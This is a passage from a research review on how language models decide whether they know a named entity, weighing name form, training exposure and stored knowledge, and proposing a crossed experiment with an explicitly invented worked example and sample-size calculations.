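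The models had not trained on the questions in this table, so their higher accuracy may mean that they became better at producing facts they had already stored, not that they learned new ones. Another experiment with Qwen2.5-7B gives a more direct comparison because it measured the taught questions and the new questions separately.

| Questions | Accuracy before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
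| Taught | 68% → 87% | 0.702 → 0.458 |
| New | 67% → 55% | 0.688 → 0.519 |

This time the training was harsher, and accuracy on new questions fell. The model judged almost every question answerable, whether taught or new. If its judgement had followed its knowledge, the model should have become more confident about the taught questions and less confident about the new ones.

The AUROC overstates the problem for the taught questions. A model that claims to know nearly every answer cannot rank questions well, but if it knows 87% of the answers, most of its claims are true.

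The results count against the simple view that a model's claims about what it knows automatically keep up with what it can retrieve. They do not show that spelling drives those claims. Fu and colleagues did not compare names, and a general shift towards saying yes or towards saying no could explain much of what they found. Training a model only on answers, with no examples of declining, might well cause such a shift.

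They also tried a method that writes facts directly into a model's weights. Accuracy on 200 edited facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while AUROC on those facts fell from 0.594 to 0.553. The change in AUROC is weak evidence because the model got only seven of the facts right before the edit, which makes the first AUROC very uncertain.

### Where in the model the judgement forms

To find which layers matter for the judgement, Fu and colleagues corrupted the subject's name in each question. They then restored the original internal state one layer at a time and measured how far this brought back the model's original yes-or-no answer.

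In Qwen2.5-7B, restoring layer 20 or 21 of 28 had the largest effect for all six wordings of the question. The effect was also strongest about two thirds of the way through other sizes of Qwen2.5. Earlier research using the same method had located factual associations only about a third of the way through a model. Training on facts also mainly changed weights in the early and middle layers, while training the judgement mainly changed those in the late layers.

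This suggests that the model judges whether it knows an entity in a separate, later step that uses what earlier layers have computed. Training could then change what the model recalls without adjusting the later step to match. Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown entities that were already clear about a third of the way through Gemma 2 2B, so a model might compute a useful signal about an entity early and then use it poorly.

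However, almost any yes/no question should depend on late layers, because the model forms its answer there. The late effect also appeared in examples where the judgement was wrong. The location of the effect therefore does not show whether the judgement depends on stored facts, fame or the form of the name.

### What training the judgement repaired

After teaching the facts, Fu and colleagues trained each model to say whether its own answers were correct. All seven ended with a higher AUROC than they had started with and kept nearly all their gains in accuracy. The models apparently had the information they needed to judge their answers better, but they had not learned to use it by learning the facts.

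Training only partly fixed the problem. Qwen2.5-14B originally said it could answer 50% of the questions it got wrong, and this rose to 79% after both rounds of training. It had become better at ranking questions but also more likely to say yes. The AUROC of two older Llama 2 models stayed at 0.500, although they answered 64% and 70% of the questions correctly.

A trained judgement can also go out of date. In another experiment, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B three batches of facts and trained a separate component to judge which questions the model could answer. When they left this component unchanged after the first batch, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 by the third, and the share of wrongly answered questions that it had judged answerable rose from 46% to 75%. When they retrained it for each batch, its AUROC stayed at about 0.80.

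In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5 1.5B about fictional events that no model could have seen before. Its accuracy rose from 1.45% to 51.64%, but its ability to tell which questions it could answer barely changed (d′ went from 0.23 to 0.20). The researchers then trained its judgement on ordinary trivia, using many slightly altered copies of the model and moving its weights towards the copies that did best. The d′ for the fictional questions rose to 0.65, although the model had never been trained to judge them.

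Fame in the original training text cannot explain this improvement. Park and colleagues conclude that the model was not relying on familiar wording either, but this is less certain. They taught it half of the fictional question-and-answer pairs, and it then got about half of the answers right. If the test included both taught and untaught pairs, the model could have improved just by recognising the questions it had seen. The first result is easier to interpret. Learning many new facts did not by itself improve the model's judgement of what it knew.

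### Changing the words around a question

A judgement can also change when neither the name nor the model's stored knowledge does. Fu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B whose judgement they had already trained. They put short texts before 1,460 questions, after removing any text that contained the answer.

| Text before the question | Average "yes" score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
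| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

Unrelated words cut the average score by more than two thirds, even though the model answered slightly more questions correctly. Incorrect sentences on the right topic produced the highest score and the lowest accuracy. People can also feel they know an answer because the terms around it are familiar.

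In a second test, the researchers selected 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. Its average score was 0.413 when its wrong answers varied the most and 0.808 when it nearly always gave the same one. This resembles Koriat's finding that wrong letters made people more confident. The overall correlation was modest, at 0.24, and the most consistent group had only 31 questions.

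Both results are hard to explain if the judgement depends only on true facts the model can retrieve. They suggest it depends partly on how well the context fits and how readily some answer comes to mind, neither of which involves spelling. The researchers did not run the same tests on an untrained judgement, so the training they gave the model may have created this sensitivity.

### Facts that models store but do not recall

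Counting only correct answers misses facts that a model has encoded but fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how common such facts are.

In the encoding tests, each model received the original article up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words. The recall questions did not include the article.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. When they could reason before answering, they still missed 11–12%. These models are no longer the best available, but their results show that recall can fail often even when a model has stored nearly all the facts.

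The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The two rows on recall include only facts that the model had encoded.

| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Popularity affected recall much more than storage. A model may therefore claim to know famous entities more often than obscure ones because it recalls facts about them more easily, even if it has stored facts about both. This makes it harder to separate the exposure and knowledge accounts by comparing only famous and obscure names.

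The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of the two encoding tests but must answer all four recall questions correctly. A model that answers three of the four fails the recall criterion, even though we would ordinarily say it can still access the fact.

Even so, the results show that a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model lacks the knowledge. They also leave open two versions of the knowledge account, in which a model's claim to know an entity depends either on the facts it has encoded or on the facts it can retrieve. In the first version, a model could reasonably claim to know an obscure person and then fail to answer questions about them. In the second, that claim would be false, though it might become true once the model has time to reason. Calderon and colleagues did not ask the models to judge their own knowledge, so their results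 can't show which version is right.

### Words that models fail to produce

Xia and colleagues asked six models to name words from their definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and gave each model 21 attempts per word. Qwen2.5-72B's failure to name *unilateralism* was one of many. Depending on the model, all 21 attempts failed for 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones.

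The researchers then asked the models to choose each missing word from four options. In English, the models recognised about 11 missing words for every one they did not. This is weak evidence that they had stored the words, because a model can use the definition to pick the right option. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another word that roughly fitted, the models consistently chose the replacement 29–41% of the time.

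In a better test, without options, the researchers told the model the word's first letter, or first character in Chinese, and gave it another 20 attempts. For comparison, they also gave it 20 more attempts without the hint.

| Hint | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

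In English, models produced the right word 50 percentage points more often when given the correct letter. They must already have had some information about most of these words, since one letter cannot supply the rest of a word. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, also found signs of an object's name in the internal states of three small models that had read only a description of it. It is still unclear whether these signs differ when a model fails to name the object.

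The hint may work by letting the model search all the words it knows for one that fits both the definition and the letter, rather than by helping it retrieve a particular memory. When the researchers hinted at a different real word that fitted the definition about equally well, the models produced it 33% of the time, compared with 62% for the right word. This is evidence for a more specific memory, but it comes from only 44 English words, and the Chinese results showed no clear difference.

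Xia and colleagues left out proper names because people retrieve them differently from ordinary words, so their results may not apply to people, places or products. Giving the first letter as a hint also had almost no effect on other kinds of facts, such as capital cities and chemical elements. When the models recognised a fact but could not produce it, the correct first letter led to the answer only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a wrong letter.

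The direction of the task also matters, because the models had to find a name from a description, whereas a familiarity claim starts with the name. When the researchers supplied the missing words that the models had recognised, the models correctly defined 39–81% of them, depending on the model and language. So a model can fail to produce a name and still be right to say it knows the name when it sees it.

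### What the models said about their failures

Xia and colleagues gave each model a definition, and the model could give the word, say that it knew the word but could not retrieve it, or say that it did not know the word. If the second reply reflected stored knowledge, models should have used it more often for missing words they could recognise than for those they could not.

The models were not reliably more or less likely to give this reply for recognised words. When the researchers asked right after rejecting a model's wrong answer, the odds of the reply were 1.06 times as high for recognised words as for unrecognised ones, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 1.50, so a modest difference is still possible.

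The number of such replies varied widely between models. In a larger group of 14 models, one chose this reply for 4 of the 1,503 English definitions and another for 1,468. The timing of the question also mattered. Llama 3.1 70B gave the reply only 10 times when asked in a new conversation, but for 78% of its recognised failures when asked right after a wrong answer. Its stored knowledge was the same in both cases, so the number of these replies alone is a poor measure of what a model knows.

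Signals computed from the models were more useful for telling failures from successes. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two languages.

| Signal | AUROC for failure or success |
|---|---|
| Variation among 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 |
| Probe of internal states | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 |
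| Written confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 |

None of these signals reliably separated recognised failures from unrecognised ones. They help predict whether a model will produce the right word, but provide little information about whether it has stored a word it cannot produce.

Even the successful signals may mostly reflect how hard a word is for models in general. The average failure rate of the other five models predicted a given model's failures with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93, better than the probe of that model's internal states did.

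## An experiment that can tell the three accounts apart

No study so far has separately varied how a name looks, how often a model has seen it, and whether the model can state facts about its bearer. An experiment could do this with six groups of names. Half the names would be highly wordlike and half would look odd. Each half would contain equal numbers of:

- *known* names, about which the model can retrieve facts;
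- *seen-only* names, which occur in the training text although the model can retrieve no facts about their bearers;
- *unseen* names, which never occur in the training text.

The table shows how often a model should claim to know each group if one account were the whole truth.

| Group of names | Form account | Knowledge account | Exposure account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordlike, known | High | High | High |
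| Odd, known | Low | High | High |
| Wordlike, seen-only | High | Low | High |
| Odd, seen-only | Low | Low | High |
| Wordlike, unseen | High | Low | Low |
| Odd, unseen | Low | Low | Low |

All three accounts predict that the model will claim to know a wordlike known name such as LeBron James but not an odd unseen one such as Xarzith, so comparing the two cannot tell the accounts apart. Names the model has seen but does not know can separate exposure from knowledge, but only if they are about as common in the training text as the known names. If the known names were a hundred times more common, exposure alone could explain why the model claims to know them more often.

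### Finding names that a model has seen but knows nothing about

Most developers keep their training text private, so outsiders can't tell whether a commercial model has seen a name 500 times or never. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are an exception because anyone can download and search their training text.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models and counted how often each of 2,000 entities occurs under its various names. The indexing took 16 large computers seven days, and the project needed about 100 terabytes of storage. Wikipedia page views would have been a poor substitute, since their average correlation with the counts was only 0.10 among the 200 rarest entities of each type.

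The researchers also asked the models which of two entities is more popular. The larger model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.80 with the counts, but the sample included only very rare and very common entities, and a ranking that only separated those two groups would reach 0.75. Among the rare entities alone, the correlation was 0.31. The models' judgements of popularity therefore reflect exposure to some extent, but the researchers did not ask whether the models knew the entities.

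Seen-only names probably belong to people who appear in race results, film credits or staff lists. Even a race result contains the fact that the person ran, so researchers should read some of the passages and ask the model about whatever facts they contain. They also need to check how many people share each name, because a search for "Wilson Brown" counts everyone called that. Wordlike names are especially likely to be shared by several people.

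Confirming that a name is absent from a model's training data requires searching all of that data. For OLMo 2, *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* estimated frequencies from a random 10% of documents, which is enough for common names. But a name that occurs in ten documents has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being missing from such a sample and wrongly counted as unseen.

An invented name may also have appeared in a model's training text. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) searched for invented names in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. Depending on the type of fact, the median invented name occurred between zero and two times, compared with 112 to 1,989 times for real names. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) removed invented names that matched entries in databases of places, drugs and diseases, but acknowledges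 that this doesn't test whether the remaining names are absent from the training text. A search for invented names must also cover the chat training examples, which developers add after the main training text.

Counts vary enormously, so researchers usually take logarithms. *MemoReason* (2026) uses

exposure = log₁₀(1 + count)

which gives 0 for an unseen name, 1 for nine occurrences and 3 for 999.

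### Measuring how a name looks

The experiment needs at least three measures of form, because models may respond to letters, to tokens or to whole phrases.

For letters, researchers could calculate OLD20, the average distance from a name to the 20 closest strings in a list that counts each real name once. They could add a letter-sequence score, but a simple one would give many odd names a probability of zero, as it did for *zinth*. Ku and Pierrehumbert avoid this by reserving some probability for unseen sequences. If a letter occurs *c* times and is followed by *t* different letters, a letter that follows it *k* times has probability *k* / (*c* + *t*), and the letters that never follow it share *t* / (*c* + *t*). In the ten-word language that includes *shank*, *sink* and *stink*, *s* occurs six times and is followed by four different letters. Three of those times the next letter is *h*, so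 *h* has probability 3/10 instead of 3/6, and the letters that never follow *s* share 4/10.

Researchers need to count tokens with the tokenizer of the model they are testing. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) warns that names matched on social associations, such as gender, may still differ in how directly a particular model represents them. Tokenizers can differ even within one model family. Brzezinka's obscure athletes had longer names than the famous ones under the smaller models' tokenizer, but slightly shorter names under the larger models' tokenizer (6.0 tokens for the obscure athletes and 6.2 for the famous ones).

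Name probability is harder to use, because a model assigns a higher probability to a full name it has often seen. The score would then measure exposure as well as form. One solution is to calculate it from the parts:

log P(first name) + log P(surname)

Wilson Brown would score highly whether or not anyone had written about a person of that name.

### Checking what the model can retrieve

Researchers could classify a name as known or seen-only by asking the model ten open questions about the entity it names, several times each. The questions should start from the name, as the familiarity claim does. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggle to produce an answer when a question reverses the direction in which they learned a fact, although they can still pick the answer from a list.

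Repeated attempts matter because recall is unreliable. *LUMOS* (2026) asks each open question 11 times, and its entities include some that occur exactly once in OLMo 2's training text. If a model produces a fact in 20% of attempts, it will fail all 11 about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹). With a single attempt, it would fail 80% of the time, and many known names would be wrongly placed in the seen-only group.

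Some correct answers are guesses. Researchers can measure the *guessing floor* by asking the same questions about unseen names of the same kind. If the model says that 40% of invented people with Polish-looking names were born in Poland, a correct "Poland" for a real person with such a name is weak evidence of knowledge. A reasonable rule would count a fact as known only if the model gives it in at least half its attempts and rarely gives the same answer for similar invented names. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses a related check, removing questions about fictional events that a strong model can answer without reading the documents.

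Researchers would have to calculate scores and a guessing floor separately for each model, because Li and Shi found that the few points awarded for fictional entities went mainly to smaller open models, which more often invent plausible details. A name may also be known to one model and seen-only to another. This difference is useful for comparing the two OLMo models that Mozafari and colleagues studied, because both learned from the same text. If the 32-billion-parameter model can state facts about a person and the 7-billion-parameter model can't, the name's form and exposure are the same for both and only the knowledge differs. The models may also differ in how readily they say yes, so researchers would have to compare them on other names too.

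### Asking for the claim first

The familiarity question should come before any questions about facts, in a separate conversation. Otherwise the model may say it knows a person because it has just written a biography of them. Park and colleagues separate the two kinds of question for this reason.

The question should not imply that the person exists or give any information about them. "Do you know of anyone called Leo Barnhorst?" is suitable, but "What do you know about the basketball player Leo Barnhorst?" is not. Researchers should use several wordings, sometimes offering "no" before "yes", and record both the model's written answer and the probability it assigns to "yes".

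The list should mix real and invented names in random order. A model that receives each name in a new conversation can't detect the mixture, but the researchers need both kinds to measure its general readiness to say yes. Park and colleagues' results show how that readiness can inflate accuracy. When asked whether it could answer trivia questions, Gemini 3 Flash was right about itself 91% of the time, compared with 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini scored higher because it said yes to 96% of the questions and happened to know most of the answers. It was worse than Claude at telling which questions it could answer, with a d′ of 0.68 compared with 0.95.

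### A worked example

Suppose researchers test 700 names in each group and count one answer per name. All the results below are invented.

| | Odd names: claims to know | Wordlike names: claims to know |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 70 (10%) | 105 (15%) |
| Seen-only | 140 (20%) | 210 (30%) |
| Known | 560 (80%) | 574 (82%) |

A *logistic regression* can estimate how much each factor contributes. It works with the *odds*, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, because equal changes in percentage points mean different things near 0% and near 50%. Let *W* be 1 for a wordlike name, *E* be 1 for a name in the training text and *K* be 1 for a name about which the model can retrieve facts, and let each be 0 otherwise. The model is

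log(odds of yes) = b₀ + b₁W + b₂E + b₃K + b₄(W × E) + b₅(W × K)

It has no term for *E* × *K*, because every known name has also occurred in the training text. With six groups and six coefficients, the regression fits the invented results exactly. For example, b₁ compares wordlike and odd unseen names:

b₁ = log(0.15 / 0.85) − log(0.10 / 0.90) = −1.73 + 2.20 = 0.46

| Coefficient | Estimate (95% interval) | Effect on the odds |
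|---|---|---|
| b₁: wordlikeness | 0.46 (0.14 to 0.79) | × 1.59 |
| b₂: exposure | 0.81 (0.50 to 1.12) | × 2.25 |
| b₃: knowledge | 2.77 (2.51 to 3.03) | × 16 |
| b₄: wordlikeness × exposure | 0.08 (−0.33 to 0.48) | × 1.08 |
| b₅: wordlikeness × knowledge | −0.41 (−0.77 to −0.05) | × 0.66 |

The intercept, b₀, is −2.20. It corresponds to the 10% of odd, unseen names that the model claims to know, so it mostly reflects a general tendency to say yes.

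The wordlikeness coefficient (b₁) applies to unseen names, and the form account predicts that it will be clearly positive. The exposure coefficient (b₂) compares odd seen-only names with odd unseen ones. The knowledge coefficient (b₃) compares odd known names with odd seen-only ones, and it isolates the effect of knowledge only if the two groups have similar counts.

Wordlikeness has about the same effect for seen-only names as for unseen ones, since the interval for b₄ includes zero. Its effect is weaker for names the model knows facts about (b₅), as studies of human readers would suggest.

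If one account fully explained the model's judgments, only its coefficient would differ from zero. In the invented results, all three main coefficients are positive, and knowledge has by far the largest effect. These results fit the knowledge account best, but they conflict with the claim that only knowledge matters.

Dividing names into high and low groups discards information, so a real analysis should also use the scores themselves. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a precedent in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, where they asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France occurs about 212 million times in OLMo 2's training text and Brazil 67 million, but Brazil has about 15 times the area. A model that judges by frequency should therefore give the wrong answer.

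Chan and colleagues predicted the models' choices from the ratio of the counts, the ratio of the true values and the order of the two names. They put these factors on a common scale, then removed each in turn to see how much worse the predictions became. The ratio of the counts mattered most early in training, and the order of the names mattered most later. On questions about countries' areas, only the two largest models eventually relied mainly on the true values. A small OLMo model might therefore depend on exposure in a way that a larger one would not, so the experiment should include the largest model whose training text is available.

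A regression cannot correct for a poor measure of what the model knows. Suppose exposure has no effect, and the model knows facts about a tenth of the odd names in the seen-only group, but the questions missed those facts. The model would claim to know 80% of those names and 10% of the rest, or 17% overall. The exposure coefficient would then be 0.61, about three quarters of its value in the worked example.

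### How many names the experiment needs

Suppose the model falsely claims to know 10% of odd unseen names and 15% of wordlike ones. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the standard normal curve, and the number of names per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

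If the rates were 10% and 20%, about 200 names per group would be enough.

Testing an interaction takes more data. Researchers would need about 1,250 names in each of the four groups to show that the same five-point difference disappears in another state, where the model claims to know 10% of both odd and wordlike names.

Asking about each name in several wordings adds less information than asking about more names, because answers about the same name tend to agree. If the answers to four wordings have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they provide as much information as 1.6 independent answers, so about 425 names with four wordings each would be as informative as 680 names with one.

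### Four designs compared

The crossed experiment relies on names that already exist in the training text. Four other designs are possible, three of which are simpler.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs: a real and an invented name that look equally typical | Whether something other than the measured form affects the claims | Whether that is exposure or knowledge |
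| Inverted pairs: the invented name looks more typical than the real one | Whether form can outweigh experience with the real name | Whether experience means exposure or knowledge |
| Alternative names: two names for one entity | Whether claims change when the entity stays the same | Whether the cause is form, exposure to the name or access to the facts |
| Trained entities: invented entities with randomly assigned names | What each factor causes | Whether ordinary training has the same effects |

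Matched pairs are the easiest to build. In *Around the world in 60 words*, van Rijn, Sun and colleagues (2023) made pseudowords such as *washioneer* and paired them with rare real words that have similar five-letter sequences. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, judged 98% of the English items correctly, compared with 86% for people from Britain. Typical letter sequences were therefore not enough to make GPT-3 accept a pseudoword. However, its training data probably included the real words and not the pseudowords, so its success could come from exposure to the words or from knowledge of their meanings. The test was also short and contained no names.

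Inverted pairs, which Ku and Pierrehumbert used with small models, are a harder test, but equal rates for the two names could mean either that form has no effect or that its effect cancels out that of experience. Adding matched pairs can help distinguish these possibilities.

Alternative names, like those in RedirectQA, remove differences between entities but not differences in exposure or retrieval.

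### Giving names to entities at random

All designs that use real entities share a weakness. Names that look odd in English often belong to people from other language communities, about whom English text may contain less. Researchers can measure and adjust for some of these differences, but not for ones they haven't thought of.

Random assignment solves this problem. Researchers would invent several thousand people and write a short life for each. They would also invent as many names, half wordlike and half odd, none of them already in the training text. They would then randomly assign each person a name and one of three conditions: the model reads the life, reads only lists that contain the name, or never sees the name.

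Any association between how a name looks and the rest of a person's life would then be due to chance, and with thousands of names it would be small. Researchers can also make all the known and seen-only names occur equally often, say 50 times each, so frequency can't explain a difference between the two groups.

They could go further by training three copies of the model and rotating the names, so that a name known to one copy is seen-only for another and unseen for the third. Each name could then be compared with itself across the copies, even if it happened to resemble a real one. Rotation can't separate the aspects of form, since a wordlike name may have common letter sequences, common tokens or both. To separate them, they would need to choose some names with common tokens and unusual letter sequences, and others with the reverse.

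Several studies have trained models on invented entities, but none tested whether a name's form affects a model's claims to know the entity. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) invents 10,000 people and draws their names and most of the facts about them independently at random. The names all consist of ordinary English parts, so they don't vary much in how wordlike they are.

The closest study that measures abstention is *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025). They invented 20,000 people and linked their surnames to facts about them, much as surnames ending in *-kov* suggest a Russian birthplace. They varied the strength of this link from none to complete. They also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about people the models had never encountered, then asked about 5,000 other unseen people.

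The models abstained less often when surnames were more strongly linked to the facts, and larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better than smaller ones. Familiar surnames apparently led the models to answer questions about people they had never encountered. This supports the view that the parts of a name can encourage false answers, although the surnames here were informative about the facts as well as familiar. An experiment on wordlikeness must use names that are independent of the facts, so that the model cannot guess a person's details from the surname.

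Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, came closest to varying the form of names. They taught models which countries invented places are in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as *Bergadena*, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as *Loc_fcfb46ee*. The models learned all the new facts for both kinds of name. They then measured how well the models remembered real places. They did not measure whether the models claimed to know the invented ones, but a researcher could add that question with little extra work.

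### What extra training can distort

Training from scratch would give the cleanest results, because the model would learn about the invented people during its ordinary training. But it is expensive, and the small models most researchers can afford to train are poor at answering questions. *Fine-tuning*, or further training of a finished model, is cheaper but can alter the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure.

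Kaplan and colleagues found that learning facts about new places reduced accuracy on real places more when the new names resembled real ones. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 2.1 percentage points when the new places had codes for names and by 10.3 points when their names resembled real ones. Names that mixed real parts with pieces of code led to drops of 3.8 and 7.2 points. With a million new facts, the drop reached 39 points for names that resembled real ones but stayed between 0 and 4 points for codes.

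Their explanation is that a model stores new and old facts in the same weights. Learning a fact about one name disturbs a stored fact about another roughly in proportion to

similarity between the model's internal states for the two names × effect of the new answer on the old one

The model represents *Bergadena* and *Milan* similarly, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece. In the naming experiment, fine-tuning on wordlike names could therefore do the most damage to what the model knows about real people with wordlike names, which would distort any comparison with real people.

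Kaplan and colleagues reduced this damage by penalising the model whenever its predictions moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. In a test with real facts that the model had not known, the penalty cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty.

Odd names might also be harder to learn. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model could retrieve nothing about new entities with uncommon names, whereas Kaplan's models learned even the random codes perfectly. The outcome seems to depend on the training method, so researchers must confirm that the model recalls facts about known entities equally well whether their names are wordlike or odd. Otherwise, a difference that appears to come from wordlikeness could come from how well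 the model learned the facts.

The names the model is meant to know should also appear in varied documents, mixed with plenty of ordinary text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on fictional events and found that news articles, blog posts and other varied documents improved the models' answers more than structured lists of the same facts did. The fictional texts made up only 5% of each training batch, with ordinary web text making up the rest. When the share was 50% or 100%, the models memorised the wording, with no visible period in which their learning carried over to new text.

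Finally, learning new facts can make a model more likely to answer any question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. The unseen names can reveal this effect, because without it the model should claim to know them about as often after training as before. If the rate rises from 10% to 40%, for example, training has made the model more likely to say yes in general.

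### How the experiment can fail

**An unseen name exists under another spelling.** Jung and Gonen had a model suggest variants of 2,260 invented names. For 156 of the names (6.9%), at least one variant appeared in their document collection. This problem shows up when the model gives specific facts about an "unseen" name that are true of something real. Removing those 156 names hardly changed their results, but even a few could matter when the expected difference is only five points.

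**An invented name may closely resemble a real one.** If the model reads *Wilsom Brown* as a misspelling of *Wilson Brown*, it may correctly claim to know the person the user probably meant. False claims will then cluster on names that are one or two letters away from a well-known one, and follow-up answers will describe the well-known person. Van Rijn and colleagues screened out pseudowords that looked like typing errors. For names, it would be better to record the spelling distance to the closest famous name as a separate factor, because removing every name that resembles a famous one would also remove much of the variation in how names look, which the form account is about.

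**A refusal policy can look like ignorance.** Most people with seen-only names are private individuals, and developers may train models not to discuss them. A model trained this way would deny knowing these people whatever it had stored, which would look like evidence against the exposure account. Researchers can check for this by including famous people and a second category, such as villages or products. If the model denies knowing many famous people, or if exposure has an effect for villages but not for people, a refusal policy is a likely cause.

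An experimenter can check whether web search is on by asking the model a few questions about events after the end of its training data, which it should rarely answer correctly without search. *LUMOS* contains such questions for OLMo 2, all about events after March 25, 2025.

**One group is at 0% or 100%.** If the model claims to know none of the 700 unseen names that look odd, the log-odds are minus infinity, and the regression produces an enormous coefficient with an even larger margin of error. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, and researchers can't tell whether an even odder name would lower it. The probability the model gives to "yes" may still vary when every written answer is "no", so researchers can analyse that instead. If it doesn't vary either, they need names that are harder for the model to judge.
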